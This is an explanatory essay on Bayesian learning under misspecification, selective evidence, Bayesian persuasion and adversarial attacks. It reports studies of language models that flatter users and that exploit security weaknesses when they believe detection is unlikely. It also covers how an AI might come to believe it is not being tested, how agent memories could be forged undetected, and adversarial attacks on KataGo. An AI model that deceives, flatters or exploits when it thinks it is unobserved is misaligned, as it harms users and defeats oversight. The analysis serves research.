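With sensitive customers, sales at each price are evidence against the belief that led the seller to choose that price. At $6 the seller sells 3 a day, which is closer to the prediction for weak demand, so it lowers the price. At $4 it sells 7, which is closer to the prediction for strong demand, so it raises the price again. If daily sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, a typical day's sales change the odds between weak and strong demand by a factor of about 55, so the seller soon changes its mind.

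Esponda and colleagues found that in some of Nyarko's examples the share of time spent on each action converges, even though the actions never do. They also give examples in which the shares don't converge either.

Thompson sampling does not break the cycle. Dai and colleagues classify the possible outcomes when a Thompson sampler has two hypotheses with different optimal actions. They call a case self-defeating if each action produces evidence against the hypothesis under which it is optimal, as with the sensitive customers. The posterior then never converges, but the share of time it spends in each range of values does. In this example, the two prices push the log odds equally hard in opposite directions, so the seller charges each price half the time. It takes in $23 a day on average, but could take in $28 by always charging $4.

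The case with less sensitive customers is self-confirming. At either price, the hypothesis that recommends that price predicts sales better, so the seller eventually becomes certain of one hypothesis and stays with its price. Starting from even odds, the seller has a 50% chance of ending up at $4, where it takes in $22 a day instead of $27. In the remaining case, the same hypothesis fits better at both prices, and the posterior converges to it.

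Thompson sampling's guarantee for well-specified learners does not help in these cases, because the true hypothesis is not on the seller's list and so cannot be drawn. Dai and colleagues expect fully mixed beliefs to become rarer as the list grows, since more hypotheses would have to stay in balance. More often, the evidence should rule out most of them and leave either one or a few that continue to alternate.

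### Feedback loops in language models

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk-Nash reasoning to language models that flatter or deceive their users. They imagine a model that either agrees with a user's mistake or corrects it, then receives a reward or nothing. Its beliefs have one adjustable number, θ. It assumes that agreeing earns a reward with probability θ and correcting with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a world in which both usually earn a reward.

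Suppose that agreeing earns a reward 60% of the time and correcting 80%. A model that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6 and concludes that correcting would succeed only 40% of the time, so it continues to agree. If both actions succeed less than half the time, trying either one makes the other look better, and the model alternates between them. It reliably learns to correct only when correcting succeeds more than half the time and agreeing less than half.

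Xu and colleagues tested this prediction on six language models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. They told each model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and varied the two reward probabilities over a 10 × 10 grid, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point. The models' weights did not change. They learned only from a record of their last ten choices and rewards in the prompt.

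The results broadly matched the theory. The models' median rate of agreeing with mistakes was close to zero when only correcting was well rewarded, and they agreed almost all the time when only agreeing was well rewarded. Results varied much more from run to run when both rewards were high, and the models switched most often when both were low.

These patterns do not show that the models held the false belief described in the theory. A learner with a correct model of the rewards can also get stuck on a fairly good option and never try a better one, as in the opening example. A learner that repeats an action after a reward and switches otherwise will also switch most when rewards are rare. Xu and colleagues compare their results with those of an ideal agent that already knows both reward probabilities, but this comparison cannot distinguish misspecification from ordinary incomplete learning.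 A better test would show the models the results of both actions at every step. A learner that had only failed to explore would then find the better action, while one with the single-number belief could still fail to find it.

Xu and colleagues' second experiment was about deception. At each step, the model could report a security weakness for a guaranteed 10 points, or exploit it and gain 100 points if it wasn't caught but lose 100 if it was. Exploiting scores higher on average only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. They varied this chance from 0 to 100% and used prompts to give the models different beliefs about it.

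| Belief set by the prompt | Behaviour in the last 20 of 50 steps |
|---|---|
| Risk below 10% | Exploited almost every time, even when almost certain to be caught |
| Risk above 90% | Almost never exploited, even when there was no risk |
| Risk between 10% and 60%, estimated from results | Exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop above 45% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on which beliefs an agent can hold, and that designers should make dangerous optimism impossible to represent. Their experiment is weak evidence for this. The prompt told the optimistic agent that it would "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so the agent's persistence may show only that the models followed instructions.

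The short memory also complicates the third result. After ten reports in a row, an agent could no longer see any of its earlier failures, so it might start exploiting again for lack of evidence. The experiments do show that a language model can keep making a losing choice even when it can see its past losses, at least when its instructions tell it to discount them. They did not test whether training alone can produce such a fixed belief.

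## Which environments can no amount of experience tell apart?

No amount of experience can distinguish hypotheses that give the same probabilities to everything the learner will observe, whatever it does. Such hypotheses are unidentifiable, like the two fair coins of different metals in the first section. Every likelihood ratio between them is 1, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. By contrast, a learner that has stopped exploring can still find out the truth by trying the action it has neglected.

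Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, group together hypotheses that assign the same probabilities to the data. Enough data can show which group contains the truth, but the relative probabilities of the hypotheses within a group never change. The data can therefore settle a question only if its answer is the same under every hypothesis in a group.

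A learner in this position keeps its initial doubt about which hypothesis is true, but nothing has misled it. Its predictions may be perfect, because the hypotheses it can't separate all make the same ones. The doubt matters only if a decision depends on something the learner will never observe. Doob's theorem does not guarantee that the learner will find the true hypothesis, because even the full sequence of observations would not identify it.

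### A total without its parts

Florens and Simoni give an example in which the data depend only on the sum of two unknown quantities. Suppose a learner can weigh two sealed parcels together but never separately. It expects each to weigh 5 kg, with a standard deviation of 1 kg. After many weighings it knows the total is 12 kg, so it estimates 6 kg for each parcel, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 kg. More weighings will not reduce that standard deviation.

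A second learner starts with the same estimates but is less sure of the second parcel's weight (standard deviation 3 kg). It attributes most of the extra weight to that parcel and arrives at 5.2 kg and 6.8 kg. The two learners will always disagree about the parcels, even though they agree about every future reading of the scale. A third learner, certain from the start that the parcels weigh the same, becomes certain that each weighs 6 kg, whether or not this is true.

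People usually defend an arbitrary prior by saying that enough data will make it irrelevant, but this defence fails for unidentified quantities. The posterior still exists, which is why the statistician Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that such quantities cause Bayesians no real difficulty.

### When the data leave a range

In a partially identified problem, unlimited data narrow the answer to a range but no further. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, considers a medical trial in which 60% of people follow their instructions, while the rest either never take the treatment or always take it, whatever they are told. Nobody observes how the never-takers would have done with the treatment, or the always-takers without it. These two groups make up 40% of the population, so the treatment's average effect could lie anywhere in a range 40 percentage points wide.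 In Gustafson's example, the treatment raises the chance of a good outcome by between 30 and 70 points.

Under the learner's prior, all values of the two missing success rates are equally likely. If 25% of people never take the treatment and 15% always do, the learner ends up 95% sure that the effect is between about 34 and 66 points. An effect of 32 points fits the data just as well and falls outside that range only because of the prior. Moon and Schorfheide (2012) show in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models* that, with large samples, the values a Bayesian considers most credible typically leave out part of the range that the data allow.

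According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data determine the range and the prior determines the learner's beliefs within it. Gustafson shows that the data can also affect those beliefs. If 35% of people never take the treatment and 5% always do, the range can stay the same, but the probability of an effect above 60 points rises from 13% to 21%.

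Gustafson also tested how useful these beliefs are by drawing 10,000 possible truths from the prior. The posterior typically gave the true effect about 12% more weight than a uniform distribution over the range would have. This is a favourable test, since the truths came from the learner's own prior. A more cautious learner could report only the range. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which a Bayesian's estimate of the range converges to the true range.

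### Faint clues

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) that identification is a matter of degree, which depends on how much information the data supply. Suppose an operator doesn't know whether the readings come from a real plant or a simulator. The simulator shows a glitch in one reading out of 21 on average, and the real plant never does. A glitch proves that the readings come from the simulator, while each clean reading multiplies the odds that the plant is real by 21/20, or 1.05.

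Suppose the operator starts with odds of 9 to 1 on a rehearsal, but the plant is real. The odds become even after about 45 readings, because 1.05^45 is about 9. They reach 99 to 1 on "real" after about 140 readings in total.

Once someone removes the clue that distinguishes a rehearsal from the real thing, the operator can learn nothing more about which one it is. If an engineer fixes the glitch after 20 clean readings and tells the operator, the odds stay at about 3.4 to 1 on a rehearsal for ever. If the engineer keeps the fix secret, the operator's model is misspecified, because it still assumes that a rehearsal can produce the glitch. The operator goes on treating clean readings as evidence for "real" and becomes certain of it even during a rehearsal. An AI system that is unsure whether someone is testing it faces the same two dangers of staying unsure for ever or becoming certain of something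 false.

### A limit on telling sources apart

The total variation distance (TV) between two hypotheses is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It limits how well anyone can tell them apart. Suppose "real" and "rehearsal" are equally likely beforehand, and a judge answers "real" whenever some event A occurs. If A has probability P(A) in the real plant and Q(A) in a rehearsal, then

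chance of a correct answer = ½P(A) + ½(1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½(P(A) − Q(A)) ≤ ½ + ½TV

*A Tight Superlinear Lower Bound on the Sketching Dimension* (2026) notes that the limit also holds for randomized methods. If the distance is zero, no method can do better than a coin flip.

The distance for a single reading is 1/21, so nobody can be right more than about 52% of the time. For several readings, the relevant distance is between their joint distributions, as *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) explains. For 45 readings it is 1 − (20/21)^45, or about 0.89, which raises the limit to 94%.

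The distance for one observation doesn't determine how many observations the judge needs. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 54.8% of the time are also about 1/21 apart, but it takes about 1,100 flips to tell them apart with 94% accuracy, because no single flip is decisive the way a glitch is. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains that when the two possibilities start at even odds, the squared Hellinger distance determines the number needed, up to a constant factor. The squared Hellinger distance is about 21 times larger for the glitch than for the coins.

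Uneven starting odds can make a large difference, and the same work gives a formula for them. An operator who starts at 9 to 1 on a rehearsal will guess "rehearsal" throughout the first 45 readings, whatever they show, although the readings do change the operator's confidence.

Clues can also fade. Suppose the engineers gradually improve the simulator, and the operator knows how fast. The table shows the odds that this is a rehearsal if every reading is clean.

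| Chance of a glitch in successive rehearsal readings | After 45 readings | After 160 readings | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/21 every time | 1 to 1 | 1 to 273 | certain of "real" |
| 1/21, 1/22, 1/23, … | 2.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 | certain of "real" |
| 1/21, 1/42, 1/84, … | 8.2 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 | 8.2 to 1 |

If a rehearsal's chance of a glitch halves with each reading, it has about a 91% chance of never showing one. Even infinitely many clean readings then lower the odds that the environment is a rehearsal only from 9 to 8.2. Inequalities in *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) lead to a general rule. If observations are independent and no single one can tell two environments apart, all of them together can do so only if the squared Hellinger distances between the environments' distributions for each observation add up to infinity.

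### Changes that come late

Some environments are easy to tell apart, but only after a long wait, like the earlier pair of ones for ever and a million ones followed by zeros. Now suppose that the change could come at any step. A learner gives half its prior weight to "zeros for ever" and divides the rest among the hypotheses "zeros until step n, then ones", in proportion to 1/(n(n + 1)). Each zero rules out one possible date for the change. After N zeros, the learner's probabilities are

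- 1/(N + 2) that a one will ever come
- 1/(N + 2)² that it will come next.

After 998 zeros, these are one in a thousand and one in a million. They keep falling but never reach zero.

This learner makes at most one error, since the first 1 to appear identifies the true hypothesis. But if the truth is "0s for ever", the learner can never rule out a future error. The same problem arises after each error if the sequence can switch between 0s and 1s any finite number of times. By Lu's theorem, a learner can still guarantee finitely many errors, but the limit depends on the unknown truth, so the learner can't use it to work out which error is the last.

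The learner's prior also affects how confident it should be that a pattern will last, however long the pattern has lasted already. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a population of a million ravens. A learner has seen 1,000 of them, and all 1,000 were black. If it began by treating every proportion of black ravens as equally likely, it now gives only a 0.1% probability to all million being black. Hutter calculates that a learner that instead gave half its prior weight to "all ravens are black" is now 99.9% sure of it. Yet both learners are at least 99.9% sure that the next raven will be black.

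Hutter shows that after a long run of identical observations, the universal mixture M assigns a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, to a change at step n, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. M therefore gives a change at step 2^20 a higher probability than a change at a typical step of similar size. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people expected software to fail on 1 January 2000. The bound on M's total error limits how often M can wrongly give a change a high probability, but it gives no guarantee about the next observation. An adversary could also make the change at a step that takes many bits to describe, where M would give it the least probability.

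A single error can outweigh all the learner's correct predictions. Suppose the learner can bet that the next digit is a zero, winning $1 if it is right and losing $1 million if it is wrong. With the probabilities above, betting becomes worthwhile after 999 zeros. If an adversary produces 2,000 zeros and then a one, the learner wins about $1,000 and then loses $1 million. It has made one error in 2,001 predictions, as the theorem allows.

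### When the record itself may be false

So far, the learner could trust its record of past observations. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) studies agents whose memory is part of the environment, so the environment can change that memory. An agent that doesn't act at random can partly check its memory by working out what it would have done after each recorded observation. If the record shows a different action, something has altered the record.

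An environment can get around this check. Suppose it repeatedly lets the agent act for ten steps, deletes the last five from the record, and changes the last remaining observation. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken, so the record passes the check even though half the agent's experience is missing.

A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that it would not always reveal that the whole record had been forged. They consider an agent that tries only to predict well, in one environment that always shows zeros and another that always shows ones. The agent's behaviour in both eventually becomes predictable. A third environment can then repeatedly replace the agent's entire record, switching between a history of zeros and a history of ones, each with the actions the agent would have taken. They argue that reward-seeking agents are vulnerable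 too, because they may stop exploring and become predictable.

A knowledge-seeking agent, which chooses actions to rule out as many environments as possible, may be harder to fool. Orseau and Ring argue that its actions must be unpredictable, because predictable actions would leave some environments untested, and that an environment can't forge a convincing record of actions it can't predict. They conclude that, if the agent has a reliable clock, an environment can alter the agent's record only finitely many times without detection. This argument is not a full proof. It covers only deterministic environments, and they acknowledge that an environment might be able to turn a genuine record into a consistent false one without predicting anything. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) presents a later version of the agent that does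 not mistake noise for information and learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take.

Randomness helps in some of these environments. Suppose the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state, and rewards the agent only for taking a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent does the same thing every time and never earns a reward, while an agent that flips a coin between two actions earns a reward half the time.

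An agent that knows its memory may be false must also consider how each possible environment could have produced that memory. Orseau and Ring suggest a way to do this, based on the universal mixture, for an agent that doesn't know how many steps have passed. Suppose its memory is a random string of L zeros and ones. This could be a true record of its actions, or the environment could have written the same string into its memory at every step. The chance that the agent took exactly those actions is about 2^(−L), and an environment that always writes that string has about the same prior weight. But the fixed string is in memory at every step, while a true record has length L only at step L, so their method favours the fixed string. The agent can't find out which is true by waiting to see whether the string grows, because it would have no separate memory of how long the string used to be.

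## What can someone who selects the evidence make a learner believe?

When someone selects a learner's evidence, every observation is true, but the selector decides which ones the learner sees. This is less drastic and far more common than forging the learner's memory to include things that never happened. How far the selector can mislead the learner depends on what the selector controls and how well the learner understands the selection.

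### Choosing when to stop

Suppose an experimenter wants to convince the two-coin learner that a fair coin is weighted. The experimenter keeps flipping until the results support the weighted coin, then stops and reports every flip. The learner doesn't need to correct for this, because the decision to stop depends only on flips that the learner also sees, so it doesn't change the likelihood ratio.

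In 1996 Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld proved a limit on what such an experimenter can achieve. Suppose the learner gives a hypothesis a prior probability of p, and the experimenter will stop once the posterior reaches some higher value q. From the learner's point of view, the posterior doesn't rise or fall on average, so q times the probability of success can be at most p. The experimenter therefore succeeds with probability at most p/q. Whenever this happens, the hypothesis has at most a 1 − q chance of being false. Combining the two gives

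chance of success if the hypothesis is false ≤ p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

If a learner starts at even odds, an experimenter can raise the learner's probability for a false hypothesis to 95% with probability at most 1/19, as Ville's inequality also implies. Conventional significance tests lack this protection. Someone who repeats a test at the 5% level after every flip of a fair coin will eventually get a "significant" result with probability one.

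The limit holds only if the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only a 25% or a 75% chance of heads. The learner's beliefs will keep swinging between the two, so an experimenter can wait until the learner is more than 99% sure of whichever false hypothesis the experimenter prefers.

The limit also requires countable additivity, which some Bayesians reject. Under this rule, the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. In *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld ask when an investigator can design an experiment certain to lower a hypothesis's probability. This is impossible with countably additive probabilities, because the average posterior equals the prior.

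Without countable additivity, an experimenter can make a learner certain of a hypothesis H whether or not H is true. Suppose the learner gives H a probability of one half. If H is true, a machine prints 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. If H is false, the machine prints a whole number "uniformly", so that each number has probability zero even though one of them is certain to appear. Whatever number appears has positive probability under H and zero probability under the alternative, so the experimenter only has to run the machine once for the learner to become certain of H. Goldstein (2001), in *Avoiding foregone conclusions*, calls this kind of result "seemingly paradoxical".

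### Hiding results

A selector who can hide results has much more power over an unsuspecting learner. Suppose someone flips a fair coin 100 times, gets 50 heads and shows the learner only those. If the learner believes it has seen every flip, it multiplies its odds on the weighted coin by 1.5 fifty times and reaches about 640 million to 1. Eight heads are enough to take the learner past 95%, and a fair coin produces eight heads in 16 flips on average. An experimenter who can hide tails always succeeds, while one who can choose only when to stop succeeds at most one time in 19.

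For each coin, the learner should calculate the probability that the selector would show fifty heads, which depends on the selector's rule. It goes wrong by calculating the probability that the coin would land heads fifty times.

| What the learner believes about the fifty heads | Odds after seeing them |
|---|---|
| They are the whole record | 640 million to 1 on the weighted coin |
| The selector flipped 100 times and could show only 50 flips, heads first | 1.9 to 1 on the weighted coin |
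| The selector kept flipping until there were 50 heads, then showed those | 1 to 1 |
| The selector showed every head from an unknown number of flips | 1.5 to 1 on the fair coin |
| The selector showed every head from 100 flips | 1.8 million to 1 on the fair coin |

In the last case, the learner loses no information, because it can work out that the other 50 flips were tails. If the selector always shows exactly 50 heads, the learner learns nothing, because it would have seen the same thing with either coin. The figure for an unknown number of flips assumes that the learner considered all numbers up to some high limit equally likely.

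The case with room for only 50 flips follows Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), which describes a seller with more test results than a buyer can take in. The seller shows the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Similarly, a learner who is shown fifty heads can conclude only that at least fifty flips came up heads.

A selector may also hide heads and tails at random but at different rates. Suppose it shows 90% of heads and 30% of tails. From 100 flips of a fair coin, the learner typically sees 45 heads and 15 tails, the share of heads it would expect from the weighted coin. If it ignores the selection, its odds on the weighted coin reach about 2,600 to 1. If it knows the rates, it can divide 45 by 0.9 and 15 by 0.3 to recover 50 of each. The 40 missing flips are also evidence, because the selector hides tails more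 often than heads. When the learner includes them, its odds are about 57,000 to 1 on the fair coin, so it has lost some information but isn't misled.

Zhao (2026) proves in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* that this kind of correction also works when the evidence is other learners' choices. For example, shoppers may decide one after another whether to buy a product. Each has some private evidence about its quality and sees some earlier decisions, but the website shows purchases more often than refusals. If private evidence is occasionally strong enough to overturn any earlier opinion, and the shoppers know how often the website shows each kind of decision and how many people came before them, their probability of choosing correctly tends to 1. This holds even if the website never shows a refusal, since the shoppers can subtract the purchases from the total.

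Hiding evidence is so dangerous because the selector has already seen the results. The adversary who chose inputs but did not tamper with the labels could keep a learner from identifying a rule, but could not make it believe a false one by hiding the labels that didn't fit.

### Designing the experiment

A selector can influence even a learner who knows exactly what the selector is doing. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full outcome.

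The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then guilty with probability exactly 50%, so the judge convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

The judge's average posterior still equals her prior:

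0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some experiment produces any collection of posteriors whose average is the prior, so Bayes' rule places no other constraint on the prosecutor. To find the best experiment, one can draw a graph of the selector's payoff against the learner's probability and stretch a string over the top. The string's height at the prior is the highest average payoff the selector can get. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 below 50% and 1 from there on, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a probability of 0% to 1 at 50%, and its height at the prior of 30% is 0.6. If the prior were above 50%, the string would lie on the graph there, and the prosecutor would gain nothing by investigating.

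These figures are the same as the limits on choosing when to stop. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.5, the limit is p/q = 0.6 overall and 3/7 for innocent defendants. A prosecutor who gathered evidence in small pieces could therefore do almost as well by stopping when the judge's probability reached 50%. Designing the experiment helps most when the evidence would otherwise arrive in pieces large enough to push the probability well past that threshold.

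The judge's beliefs are calibrated. Half of the defendants she considers 50% likely to be guilty are guilty. But the investigation doesn't improve her decisions. She decides correctly in 70 cases out of 100, just as she would by acquitting everyone. A stricter standard would help. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 95%, the prosecutor could get at most about 32 convictions per 100 defendants, and fewer than two of those convicted would be innocent.

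The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's prior. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors were as manipulative as possible, half of those convicted were guilty and nobody else was, so the prior is 20%. At the other extreme, all the convicted defendants and half of the acquitted ones were guilty, so the prior is 70%. The prosecutor could easily design a test for too high a prior. If the true prior is 20%, defendants flagged by the test designed for 30% have only about a 37% chance of being guilty, so the judge acquits them all.

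The average posterior equals the prior only when the average is calculated using the judge's own prior. Suppose the prosecutor believes that 60% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor then expects the judge's average posterior to be about 39% after the test that flags some innocent people, and 60% after a perfect investigation. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that, roughly, when two people have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other's opinion closer, on average, to their own prior. A selector who sincerely disagrees with the learner, and only wants to change the learner's average opinion, may therefore prefer to reveal everything.

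### When silence counts as bad news

Unlike the prosecutor, who had to report every outcome, Milgrom's seller can either prove a product's quality or keep quiet, but can't lie. Suppose quality is scored from 0 to 10, with all values equally likely. If buyers assume that a silent seller's product is average, they value it at 5. Every seller with a higher score then reveals it, so buyers infer that a silent seller's score is between 0 and 5, and value the product at 2.5. Sellers with scores above 2.5 now reveal theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a seller with a score of 0 has no reason to reveal it.

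Milgrom proves the result for any number of facts and for vague reports such as "at least 6". The seller can always choose to prove everything, so whatever the seller reports must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full facts would. But the buyer's estimates have to be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high. The seller therefore can't gain by concealing anything. This seller has none of the freedom that the prosecutor had under the same constraint, because the seller already has the facts and the buyer knows it.

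The argument holds only if the seller can't make false reports, disclosure costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. The last condition is the easiest to break. Suppose that half of all sellers have no score to show, and buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who are hiding one. Buyers then value a silent seller's product at about 4.1, and sellers hide every score below that. This valuation is correct on average, but buyers can't tell a product with a score of 1 from one that nobody tested.

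People are also less suspicious than the argument requires. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple disclosure game in which senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' reactions fairly accurately, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld.

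### How exact must the model of the selector be?

A learner that knows the selection rule can correct for it, but its idea of the rule may be slightly wrong. Zhao shows that an arbitrarily small error can prevent learners from converging on the truth. Suppose a website never shows refusals and shows each purchase to each later shopper with probability 99%, but the shoppers think it shows every purchase. They would eventually almost always choose correctly if they knew the true rate, or if the website did show every purchase.

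Now suppose the product is good, and the website fails to show a shopper the most recent purchase. The shopper takes the gap as proof that the previous person refused to buy, and infers that this person must have had strong private evidence against the product to refuse after seeing a long record of purchases. This lowers the shopper's probability that the product is good to 50% or less, however many people bought it before. If the shopper's own evidence also points slightly against the product, they refuse to buy it.

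Such a gap occurs at least 1% of the time. If private evidence points the wrong way for one shopper in five, at least 0.2% of shoppers will make the wrong choice, however many have come before them. This minimum shrinks in proportion to the error in the display rate, so Zhao's theorem doesn't show that a tiny error causes a large failure, although the actual share of wrong choices may be higher than the minimum. Zhao doesn't claim that every selection rule is this fragile. The example depends on shoppers treating a missing purchase as impossible, which lets a single gap outweigh any amount of other evidence.

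Other learners can tolerate larger errors. Suppose the two-coin learner knows the number of flips and believes that the selector shows every head, so it counts each gap as a tail. If the coin is weighted but the selector loses some heads, the learner still concludes that it is weighted as long as fewer than about 16% of them go missing. Above that, it becomes certain that the coin is fair. It can tolerate this much loss because the two hypotheses are far apart. For a learner that allows for every possible bias, any loss shifts the estimate. If 1% of the heads go missing, it settles on 74.25% instead of 75%.

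A learner could instead give some prior weight to several selection rules and update those weights on the evidence. This works only if the rules lead to different visible evidence. Suppose a coin is fair and the selector shows 90% of heads and 30% of tails. About 75% of the visible flips will be heads, just as they would be if the coin were weighted to land heads 75% of the time and the selector hid nothing. If the learner doesn't know how many flips took place, no number of visible flips can change the odds between these two explanations.

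### Experts who may not be trustworthy

Someone can also select a learner's evidence by choosing actions whose results the learner sees. Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, study a learner that sees the results of an expert's actions but not the actions themselves. A trusting learner assumes that the expert always takes the best action.

Suppose there are two slot machines and two possible worlds, with these chances of winning.

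| | Left machine | Right machine |
|---|---|---|
| World A (the true one) | 80% | 30% |
| World B | 10% | 60% |

A trusting learner expects the expert to win 80% of the time in world A and 60% in world B. In world A, an expert can mislead it by playing the right-hand machine 30% of the time, which lowers the share of wins to 65%. All of these results are real, but 65% is closer to 60% than to 80% in KL divergence, so by Berk's theorem the learner becomes certain of world B. It then plays the right-hand machine and wins 30% of the time instead of 80%. In this example, the deception works if the expert plays the worse machine more than about 19% of the time. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe a similar threshold for a general adversarial expert, beyond which the learner ends up "confidently wrong".

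The learner can still correct its belief by playing the right machine, which pays less than the learner expects. After 1,000 results from the expert, the learner's odds on world B are about 10^24 to 1, and it takes roughly 300 plays of the right machine to bring them back to even. But if the expert supplies four new results for each of the learner's plays, the misleading evidence accumulates faster than the learner can correct for it, and the learner stays wrong for ever.

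Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose that the learner should treat the expert's strategy as unknown and learn about it together with the world. In the example, this stops the expert from misleading the learner. Nobody in world B could win more than 60% of the time in the long run, so the learner can infer from a steady 65% that the true world is A. If the expert plays the right machine at least 40% of the time, the learner can't tell the worlds apart from the expert's results, because some strategy in world B would produce the same share of wins. The learner then has to rely on its own plays. Their method allows for this by estimating, at each step, whether the learner would find out more about which action is best from the expert's next result or from its own.

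Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested their method in simulations with 500 possible worlds and 20 actions. The expert took the best action half the time and otherwise chose at random. When the expert's results could in principle reveal the true world, the trusting learner kept choosing poor actions, while the learner that modelled the expert came to rely on its own results. In separate simulations with an adversarial expert, when few of the results were honest, trusting learners did worse than they would have with no expert. The researchers did not test their method against that adversary. The method also assumes that the expert never changes strategy and can't invent results, but an expert trying to deceive the learner might do either.

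## What follows for AI agents trained against adversaries?

The learners in these theorems start with explicit hypotheses and prior weights. Most AI systems are neural networks, which are trained without an explicit prior. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples. The theorems apply to such a system only to the extent that it behaves like a Bayesian learner.

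### Do trained networks update like Bayesians?

We have good reason to expect a trained network to resemble a Bayesian learner to some degree. Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a fair coin and half from one that lands heads 75% of the time. The predictor with the lowest average log loss on these sequences is the two-coin learner from the first section. A network that trains well enough should therefore predict as that learner does, with the training distribution as its prior. It would then update its predictions as it reads a sequence, even though its internal numbers no longer change. Researchers call it in-context learning when a language model learns this way from examples in its prompt.

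Several studies from 2021 to 2023 argued that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) found that language models often have biased priors about a coin, but update them roughly according to Bayes' rule when the prompt includes the results of flips.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their test concerns data whose order doesn't matter, such as coin flips. A Bayesian who knows this must give the next flip the same probability as any later one. Imagining some of the missing flips first shouldn't change its prediction on average. The two-coin learner passes. Its probability of heads starts at 62.5%, and would be 65% after a head and about 58.3% after a tail. The average is

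0.625 × 65% + 0.375 × 58.3% ≈ 62.5%

Falck and colleagues tested models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three simple artificial problems. When the models generated a short run of further data, their predictions stayed consistent, but over longer runs the predictions drifted in some settings. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data the way a Bayesian learner's would.

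This is good evidence that the models treated the order of the data as relevant, but weaker evidence that they were not Bayesian at all. A Bayesian who suspects that a coin is slowly wearing down may expect 60% heads on the next flip and 70% on the hundredth, and would fail the same test. Much of the text that language models learn from contains trends, so a prior that allows for drift would not be surprising. The models are also old, and newer ones may behave differently.

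The theory is therefore more useful for suggesting where a trained network might fail than for proving that it will. For example, the network might fail against opponents outside the range it met in training.

### Opponents that never came up in training

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by playing against itself. It plays far better than any human, but it has trained almost entirely against opponents that play as it does.

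Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though amateurs can beat it. It mainly wins by leading KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late. This "cyclic" attack also worked against other superhuman programs, and human experts learned to carry it out unaided.

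KataGo's developer suggested a cause in the online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later work on the attack. Rings of this kind are too rare in self-play for the program to learn them well, and what it learns about other large groups of stones does not carry over well enough.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had begun starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from cyclic positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case KataGo's older type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table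 shows how often these adversaries won, depending on how many "visits" the program made in searching for each move, with more visits making it stronger.

| Defence | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions (December 2023) | New, non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions (December 2023) | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
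| Cyclic positions (May 2024) | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
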